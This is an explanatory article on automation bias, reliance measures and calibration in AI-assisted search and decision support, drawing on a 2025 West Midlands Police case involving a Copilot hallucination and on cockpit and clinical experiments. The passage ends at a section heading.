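# Automation bias and calibration in AI-assisted search and decision support

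## Automation bias, calibration and the aids people rely on

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where people worked with alarms and flight computers. Most people now encounter automated aids in search results, in the machine-written answers shown above them, and in chatbots. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026. Research on automation bias overlaps with research on calibration, the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right.

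### A case from West Midlands Police

In October 2025 West Midlands Police had to advise Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group on whether visiting supporters should attend Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The group advises the city council on the safety of large events. The force's written report to the group said that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, meaning something a language model makes up.

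Checking either club's past fixtures would have exposed the error. Instead, the sentence went into a report that the most senior level of the force approved, and then to the advisory group. Nothing in the report showed that the sentence came from Copilot. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, records that the Chief Constable first told them the claim came from "social media scraping", then that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He later wrote to correct himself. The MPs accepted that nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, which appears to have been unauthorised.

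The false match cannot explain the original ban. The group decided on 16 October to refuse tickets to away supporters, and the match appeared in the report for its 24 October meeting, when it was due to reconsider the question. Other AI output may have had an effect earlier. A police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of them came from an AI search.

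Automation bias may also not be the right diagnosis. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning that the force expected trouble from these supporters and gave too much weight to whatever fitted that expectation. The same report contained errors with no known link to AI. It put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, but the force's own records had about 2,000 and the Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200. The Chief Constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, so it never received the usual check. People who did not check Copilot were not checking much else either. To show that Copilot made the difference, one would need to know whether they would have checked the same claim from a colleague. The police watchdog, the IOPC, was still investigating in August 2026. It alleges that a staff member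 took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

### Errors, trust and reliance

A *commission error* is acting on an aid's wrong advice. Copying the West Ham match into the report was a commission error, whatever the motive. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Someone would have made this error if they had asked Copilot for every recent case of disorder at the club's away matches and assumed that an incomplete list was complete.

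In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka counts following an aid's advice as a commission error only if the person didn't verify it against other available information or followed it even though that information contradicted it. This condition is useful because wrong advice can survive a reasonable check. A doctor who examines the patient and finds the same misleading sign as the computer has shown no bias. The condition also covers two quite different failures, since a person who never looked at a gauge needs a reason to look, while one who looked and still believed the computer needs a reason to believe the gauge.

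*Complacency* means monitoring an automated aid less closely than its reliability warrants. Light checking is therefore not complacent when the aid is reliable enough to justify it. For example, people don't need to repeat a calculator's long division by hand.

*Trust* is a user's attitude towards a source, and *reliance* is the behaviour of adopting or acting on its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a sequence in which beliefs about an aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on aids they trust little. A person with a deadline can paste in an answer from a chatbot that they would rate poorly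 in a survey. A questionnaire about trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of what its respondents do with AI answers.

*Overreliance* is following advice that one should have rejected, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Lee and See give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. It is difficult to judge what someone should have done, because advice that turns out wrong may still have been the best bet at the time.

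### Where the concept came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem before it had a name. It discussed industrial plants and flight decks in which a computer controlled the process and a human operator watched. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to judge whether it was doing the job properly. Bainbridge thought this was impossible. The computer processed more variables than a person could, and did so faster, so the operator could judge only whether its decisions looked acceptable.

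Bainbridge also drew on experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since a person can copy down a reading without taking it in. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has to take over in an emergency may have become a novice again. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

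Bainbridge's operators mostly watched and waited to take over. Later cockpit computers also gave advice, and in 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for what happened when pilots followed that advice. They were concerned that a device meant to reduce human error might produce new kinds of errors. In one of the experiments Skitka reports, however, people with a mostly reliable aid got more right overall than people without one, even though they missed more of the events that the aid missed.

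A year later Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings it will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal readings, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will sooner or later ignore a real fault.

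Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result. They thought abuse encouraged both misuse and disuse.

### Two senses of calibration

*Model calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives a thousand answers with 90% confidence and about 900 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. *User calibration* is the match between a user's confidence in an answer, or reliance on a source, and its accuracy. Lee and See use "calibration" in this second sense, and call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust".

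A model can be well calibrated when its user is not, and vice versa. For example, if a model assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is badly calibrated, but a regular user who has learned to read "99%" as 80% is well calibrated.

The opposite case is probably more common with products that answer in prose. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right, so it is calibrated. If the product drops the percentages and shows every answer in the same assured tone, a user with some experience of it will expect three answers in four to be right. Since 75 of the 100 are right, the user is also calibrated on average, but cannot tell a strong answer from a weak one. This matters when there is time to check only half of them. Checking the 50 weak answers would catch 20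 of the 25 errors, while checking 50 at random would catch about 12 or 13.

The user here lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Lee and See use a related term, *resolution*, for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. They also use *specificity*, for trust in a particular function rather than the whole system. An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and a pilot can learn which ones to watch. A general-purpose chatbot has no such set of modes to learn. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they excel at some hard tasks and fail at some that look simpler. A user therefore can't safely infer from a correct answer to a hard question that the system will get an easier one right.

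### Five kinds of aid

Most of the classic evidence on automation bias comes from studies of alarms and recommendations. The table compares these with the aids people use to find information. A *ranked list* is an ordinary page of search results. An *AI summary* is a machine-written answer on a search results page, such as Google's AI Overviews. A *conversational assistant* is a chatbot that answers in prose over several turns.

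| Aid | What the user sees | What evidence is visible | Who frames the question | How an error shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A light, a sound or a short message | Usually the instruments behind it, for anyone who looks | The designer, who fixed the condition and the threshold in advance | A false alarm conflicts with the instruments; a missed fault is silence, which is also what normal running sounds like |
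| Recommendation | A proposed judgement or action, such as a diagnosis | The case itself (the scan, the record, the gauges), and sometimes the aid's reasons | Mostly the designer and the task | The advice conflicts with the case, or with a view the user had already formed |
| Ranked list | Titles, site names and extracts, in order | Several separate sources, a click away | The user, in a short query | Sources disagree or look off the point; a good page that ranks too low leaves no trace |
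| AI summary | A short passage of prose, usually with links, above the list | The linked pages and the list below, once the user opens them | The user writes the query; the system decides what question it amounts to | The summary and its sources do not match, which the user finds out only by reading them |
| Conversational assistant | Prose that replies to the user, turn by turn | Often only the answer; links if the assistant has searched | The user, whose wording can carry assumptions, and whose later questions build on earlier answers | Usually it doesn't, unless the user knows better, notices a contradiction or checks elsewhere |

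Real products can fit more than one of these categories. An assistant that searches the web and cites pages is close to an AI summary, and a search page may show both a summary and a ranked list. Cooke calls Copilot a search tool. The label matters less than what the user can see and how someone would discover an error.

Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An alarm breaks this rule when it fails to sound, and generated prose breaks it more thoroughly, because a false sentence can contain the same kinds of detail as a true one. The false sentence about West Ham gave a competition, an opponent and a date.

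A large language model, the kind of program behind AI summaries and assistants, is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This training makes its prose fluent whether or not the facts are right, because a plausible false sentence looks much like a true one. A search tool gives the model real pages to work from, but the model can still misread them or invent something to fill a gap.

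### Which differences should matter

Perhaps the most important difference is whether people can see evidence that contradicts the aid. Skitka told participants that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges had plainly made a mistake. A person reading a chatbot's answer has no gauge on the screen to contradict a wrong answer, so one would expect more commission errors. These errors are also harder to call bias, because the user failed to look for better evidence rather than disregarding it.

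Omission errors are also harder to identify when an aid answers open questions. With an alarm, an experimenter can count the events a person missed because there is a fixed set that the alarm ought to report. An open question has no such set, so neither the user nor the researcher can easily say what the answer left out.

Unlike an alarm, which sounds regardless of what the operator believes, an AI search tool can repeat an expectation contained in the user's question, in better prose. This makes confirmation bias and automation bias hard to separate, as in the West Midlands case. Errors may also be corrected late or never. A fault in a plant usually becomes apparent eventually, but a false sentence in a report can remain there for years. In Birmingham, the error was corrected only after a leak to the press and questions from MPs.

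Other parts of the older work do not depend on cockpits. People tend to ask an assistant about things they do not know, so they are badly placed to judge the answer, and a long run of good answers gives them little reason to check the next one. But Bainbridge's operators might have seconds to act and no independent way to check the computer, whereas a person with a doubtful answer from an assistant can usually stop and look it up. The classic errors should therefore be rarer with assistants if they came mainly from time pressure and divided attention, but they should carry over if they came from the wish to save effort, which is a large part of why people ask.

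## How reliance is measured and when it is excessive

Saving effort is sensible when an aid is good enough, so the number of wrong answers people accept cannot by itself show that they rely on it too much. Researchers also need to know how often people reject right answers, how well they would have done alone, and how much time and effort checking would have taken. Most experiments measure only some of these.

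### Advice right or wrong, followed or overridden

The simplest measure sorts each piece of advice by whether it was right and whether the person followed it. For example, an assistant might be right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user might follow 90% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice.

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: underreliance |
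| Wrong advice (20) | 16: overreliance | 4: appropriate self-reliance |

Suppose also that this user would get 60 right working alone. Overriding right advice always gives a wrong answer, while overriding wrong advice gives a right answer half the time. The user then gets 72 + 2 = 74 right, which is 14 more than without the assistant but 6 fewer than by accepting all of its advice.

This user would do better by trusting the AI more, even though the table shows 16 cases of overreliance and only 8 of underreliance. The user's 12 overrides rejected 8 right answers and corrected only 2 wrong ones. To get more than 80 answers right while still rejecting 8 right ones, the user would have to override more than 16 of the 20 wrong answers, assuming they still corrected half of those they overrode.

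With an assistant that is right only 50 times, the same habits give 45 + 5 = 50, and the user would have done better to ignore it. No assistant would let this user beat both the assistant and their own unaided score, because they improve on their own score only if the assistant is right at least 63 times, and by then the assistant does better than they do, as it does whenever it is right more than 50 times.

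Accepting advice without judging each case can therefore be the rational policy. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, 2023) concede this for errors with no recognisable pattern. In their view, people who want the best score and cannot tell which advice is wrong should always follow an aid that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. Raees and Papangelis (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026), who reviewed 22 experimental papers, disagree, arguing that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying, even if their results improve.

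This is partly a disagreement about what the person is for. If only the score matters, deferring to the aid is the better choice in the example. But if an organisation keeps a person to catch the aid's errors, someone who accepts all of its output doesn't protect against them.

### Whether the advice changed anything

The two-by-two table cannot show whether advice made a difference. A user who had already settled on a wrong answer, and then got the same wrong answer from the assistant, counts as overreliant but would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record one answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases where the advice contradicted a wrong first answer or a right one:

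- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Without explanations, participants gave up 29.6% of their wrong answers when the advice was right (relative AI reliance) and kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave up right answers almost as often (28.1%) as wrong ones, which suggests that they tended to keep their first answer whether or not the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9%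 as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants gave up 38.9% of their wrong answers and 30.5% of their right ones, which suggests that they were a little better at telling right advice from wrong.

Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten papers used the two-by-two table, ten used Schemmer's measures, and two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, so overreliance rates from different papers often can't be compared. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices as participants, and seven simulated the AI.

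Twenty of them also asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. Schemmer's measures require this first answer, but people rarely write one down before they ask a chatbot. The results therefore describe users who have already thought about the question, and who may resist wrong advice better than users who have not.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards advice. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

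weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two towns are 200 km apart, an assistant says 300 km, and the person settles on 240 km. The weight of advice is the 40 km change divided by the 100 km gap between the first guess and the advice, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

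Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates usually works best, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, so people generally give their own guess too much weight. In a recent forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found similar weights for a personal AI (0.41) and a human expert (0.44).

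A weight of 0.5, meaning the user moved halfway from their first estimate to the assistant's, is too low if the assistant is much more accurate than the user and too high if it is much less accurate. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it measures reliance but not whether reliance was excessive. An average can also mislead, because if half the participants adopt the advice and half ignore it, the mean weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised. The measure also doesn't apply to most of what people ask a conversational assistant, since there is no midpoint between, for example, a user's first opinion about a legal dispute and the assistant's paragraph about it.

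### Relying too much and choosing badly

A person can follow advice about as often as they should and still follow the wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people follow advice from errors in which advice they follow. It defines the reliance level as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It then compares the person's score with the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same pairs of answers, knowing the odds that each is right given everything on the screen.

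Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 true-or-false questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 45 of the 50 questions about science and 15 of the 50 about the user's home town.

- Always following the assistant scores 60, and always overriding it scores 40. The better of these, 60, is the *baseline*.
- The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on science and overrides it on the town, for 45 + 35 = 80. This is the *benchmark*, and the appropriate reliance level is 50%.
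- The actual user follows the assistant on 60 questions, 30 of each kind, without regard to topic. The expected score is 52.
- An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the assistant 60 times would choose all 50 science questions and 10 about the town, for a score of 76.

The user is 28 points short of the benchmark. Only 4 of those points (80 − 76) are what Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, which comes from following the assistant too often. The other 24 (76 − 52) are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 20 points, to compare experiments with different stakes.

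Guo and colleagues applied this approach to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of roughly their own ability. Bansal and colleagues had argued that explanations didn't help because participants relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In every condition of a second experiment they reanalysed, which used hotel reviews, participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than either did alone.

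The benchmark is demanding because no real user knows the exact odds. It is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because a rule fitted to past cases can appear more accurate than it is. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which overstates the room for improvement, but they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes might make people rely less on all of its answers without helping them see which ones are wrong. Measures that increase reliance can also fail to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

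### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares them using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). A user who scores 60 alone, and 74 with the help of an AI that scores 80 alone, fits this pattern.

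The averages conceal a large split. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
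| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This fits the bird result, where people must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's.

In the cases where the AI was better than the person, the negative average is mostly not evidence of overreliance. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, and on a multiple-choice task a person who accepted every answer would have matched the AI. People could do worse than the AI only by overriding it, and by changing more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Judging better when to override the AI would have closed the gap, but so would accepting all its answers.

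Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that choose among fixed options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The 95% confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so this is not evidence that the shortfall has grown.

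AI agents carried out the newer review, from the search to the extraction of results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. The pooled experiments also differ greatly, and peer-reviewed papers test older models than the ones people now use. Still, the pattern held in a nearly entirely different set of studies and with a different kind of AI. It is not a reason to hand every task to the better performer, because users often do not know in advance which one that is.

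### When a check is worth its cost

In most of these experiments, people could only accept or override the advice. Verification adds a third option. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the effort of a check (in the same units as L), and d the chance that a check finds and fixes an error if there is one.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With a check, the user always pays c, and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check fails, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that a check pays when

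(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 minutes to put right, and a check takes 4 minutes and fixes 80% of errors. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, a check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 minutes on average, so it is well worth 4. At 95% it saves exactly 4. Above that, a user who checks every answer is wasting time. Over 1,000 answers, a sensible user does as follows:

| Assistant is right | Wrong answers | Does the user check? | Errors that get through | Minutes lost to checks and errors |
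|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Yes | 20 | 6,000 |
| 94% | 60 | Yes | 12 | 5,200 |
| 96% | 40 | No | 40 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 10 | No | 10 | 1,000 |

When the assistant's accuracy improves from 94% to 96%, more than three times as many errors get through because nobody is looking for them, but the user is still better off. The number of AI errors in finished work can therefore rise even when the AI has improved and users are behaving sensibly.

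The sudden jump occurs because this user either checks fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a user who can choose how long to check. In its example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair once found, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking then saves time on average when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 16 minutes at an error rate of 20% and about 4 minutes at 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Until the error rate falls below that level and the user can stop checking, a better AI model saves time but does not reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error.

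*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided, and explanations that were easy to check reduced it more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. Their results show that people adjust their reliance in the right direction when the effort or reward changes, but don't show that people check the right amount.

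Even people who follow the rule will probably often check too little, for several reasons. One is that someone else may bear the loss. Suppose the error in the first example loses the user 20 minutes and the employer 1,000 minutes. The user should check only if more than 25% of answers are wrong, but the employer would want them to check if more than 0.5% are. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a formal model to show that when workers' interests differ from their employer's in this way, even workers without any bias can rationally delegate too much and do worse work than they did without AI. Holding workers responsible for errors might help in this case, but training them to resist automation bias would not.

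Checks may also get worse as errors get rarer, so that d falls as p rises. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first example, the error rate at which a check breaks even would double from 5% to 10%. People would then miss rare errors both because they check less and because their checks are worse.

Finally, users have to estimate p, the probability that a particular answer is correct, but experience mostly teaches them only the system's average accuracy. A confidence score could provide that estimate if the model were well calibrated. Researchers commonly assess calibration with *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

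Underestimating the error rate p wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, when more than 8.5% of drafts contain errors, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the time lost to missed errors. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. It is also hard to establish that an assistant is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, one would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

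The rule undervalues some checks because it counts only what a check saves on the current answer. The user also learns something about p from each check, which improves later decisions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as errors become rarer, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping trust calibrated. It can make sense to check an occasional answer from a very good assistant even when the check isn't worthwhile under the rule.

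### What supplied errors can show

A good assistant makes few mistakes, so researchers would need many questions to observe enough natural ones. Many experimenters supply wrong advice instead. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews for their experiment so that it was right on half.

An experiment of this kind can measure susceptibility, meaning how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to different designs, it can also show which design makes them more susceptible. It cannot show whether the aid does net harm in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the user in the first example follows 80% of wrong advice regardless of how often the assistant is wrong. Compared with working alone, this user loses 10 points with an assistant that is right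 50 times in 100, but gains about 28 with one that is right 98 times in 100.

In the hotel review experiment, for example, the accuracy of participants who saw no explanations fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. Suppose they had met the classifier's errors at their natural rate, switched answers as often as they did in the experiment, and started out equally accurate on the reviews it got right and the ones it got wrong. In every 100 reviews, they would have corrected about 11 wrong answers and changed about 2 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy to roughly 65%. The same behaviour that lowered accuracy in the experiment would therefore have raised it in normal use, though accepting every verdict would have raised it much further, to 86%.

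This projection is rough, because people also change their behaviour when they see more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it to win 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. So if people can see the errors, an experiment that makes half the advice wrong may understate how readily they would follow a tool that is usually right. If they get no feedback, as in the main part of the hotel-review experiment, they have little reason to become more careful.

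Errors planted by experimenters may be easier or harder to notice than those the assistant makes on its own, and participants in a laboratory task may have no other source to check. To measure net harm, an experiment would need errors of the kind and frequency that the assistant makes in normal use, a comparison group working without the assistant, and the usual opportunities to check answers.

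## How decision aids lead people to act wrongly or miss problems

Much of what researchers know about automation bias comes from planting errors in cockpit simulators, which they have done since the early 1990s, and watching how pilots and students respond. They usually describe a sequence that starts when an aid gives a cue, such as a warning message, or gives none. The person treats that as enough, turns to something else, and then fails to check other evidence or gives it too little weight. Acting on a wrong cue is a commission error, and failing to act because the aid wrongly gave no cue is an omission error.

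### Cockpit experiments

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots on simulated flights in which the crew-alerting display falsely reported an engine fire. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. The pilots also missed more than half of the failures that triggered no alert.

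Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see, and some described evidence that had never been there. People who misremember in this way do not know they skipped a check, so surveys that rely on self-reports probably overstate how often people check an aid's output.

Every pilot in that study had the automated display, so we can't tell from the shutdowns alone how much of the problem came from automation. Aviation Today describes a separate experiment in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft for them.

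Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran a larger comparison with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had only the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid, which they knew to be less reliable than the gauges. When the aid gave no alert for an event that the gauges showed, aided students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only gauges. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, aided students followed them about 65% of the time.

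Skitka's NASA report gives a somewhat smaller gap for the missed events (65% correct with the aid, 97% without). Across all events, the aided students did better (88.67% correct, against 83.68%). Students with only gauges did much better on the events the computer missed than on events in general, so the computer failed where people needed it least. If it had failed on hard events, which unaided students also often get wrong, the gap between the groups would probably have been smaller. The test is still somewhat plausible as a model of a chatbot, since chatbots can do well on some hard tasks and fail on some easy ones.

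### Attention, effort and authority

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what makes people stop checking an automatic system for failures. Across two experiments, a total of 40 people worked at a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 9 or 14 of every 16 malfunctions caught. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

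People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while people whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures with either kind of system. Participants in the first experiment evidently missed failures because they were looking elsewhere, not because the failures were hard to see.

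Parasuraman and Manzey built on this result in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. On their account, a person with several tasks takes attention from whichever one seems to need it least, usually the automated one. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so each unchecked output makes the next check less likely. Noticing a failure makes the person more likely to check, but a reliable aid seldom fails, and a person who isn't checking will miss some failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither practice nor instructions would reliably prevent them.

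Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports an experiment with computer-generated drug warnings, describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people have followed wrong advice after opening information that was sufficient to show it was wrong. Laziness does not easily explain this, because they had already made the effort to open the information.

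Skitka and her colleagues offered several other explanations:

- *Saving effort.* People take the least demanding route to an answer, and an aid provides one.
- *Deferring to authority.* People see the computer as smarter than they are, and obey it much as they would obey an expert.
- *Sharing responsibility.* People work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as another member of the group.

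Aviation Today adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt themselves and assume that they, rather than the computer, have missed something.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should check more when they have more to lose from a mistake, as participants did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. If they have handed over responsibility, holding them accountable should help. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. This correlation is weaker evidence, because careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

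The monitoring experiments support the attention account mainly when people are busy with other tasks, and someone reading a chatbot's answer often is not.

### How hard it is to check

Research in medicine suggests that people with a single task are also at risk. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers and reviewed 74, focusing on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors and nurses on diagnosis or treatment. Their pooled estimate was that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if clinicians got 40 of 100 difficult cases wrong without the software, they would get about 50 wrong with wrong advice.

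Many of those clinicians were doing one task at a time. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias did occur in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which checking the advice was complicated. The prevailing view in older work on cockpits and control rooms was that it occurred only when people had several tasks. The review compared the medical studies with that older work and kept 40 of 890 papers, all with tasks that participants could have done by hand and advice that they could have checked.

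A pilot can check an engine warning against a gauge at a glance, but a doctor checking whether two drugs interact may have to read several reference entries and relate them to the patient's dose and kidney function, which amounts to doing the task again. Lyell and Coiera suggest that automation bias depends on mental load, and that a second task is only one way of adding to it. This would explain why Parasuraman's participants did so well when they only had to watch gauges, which is easy.

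The argument relies on comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways. Only six of the 40 studies were in health care, and few tested whether people with the aid made significantly more errors than people without it. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later examined checking directly in an experiment on electronic prescribing. Participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug references when the software gave alerts. When the alerts were wrong, participants who checked less made more prescribing errors.

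An AI assistant's answer to an open question, with no gauge beside it, is closer to the drug interaction than to the engine warning.

### AI readings of scans and tables

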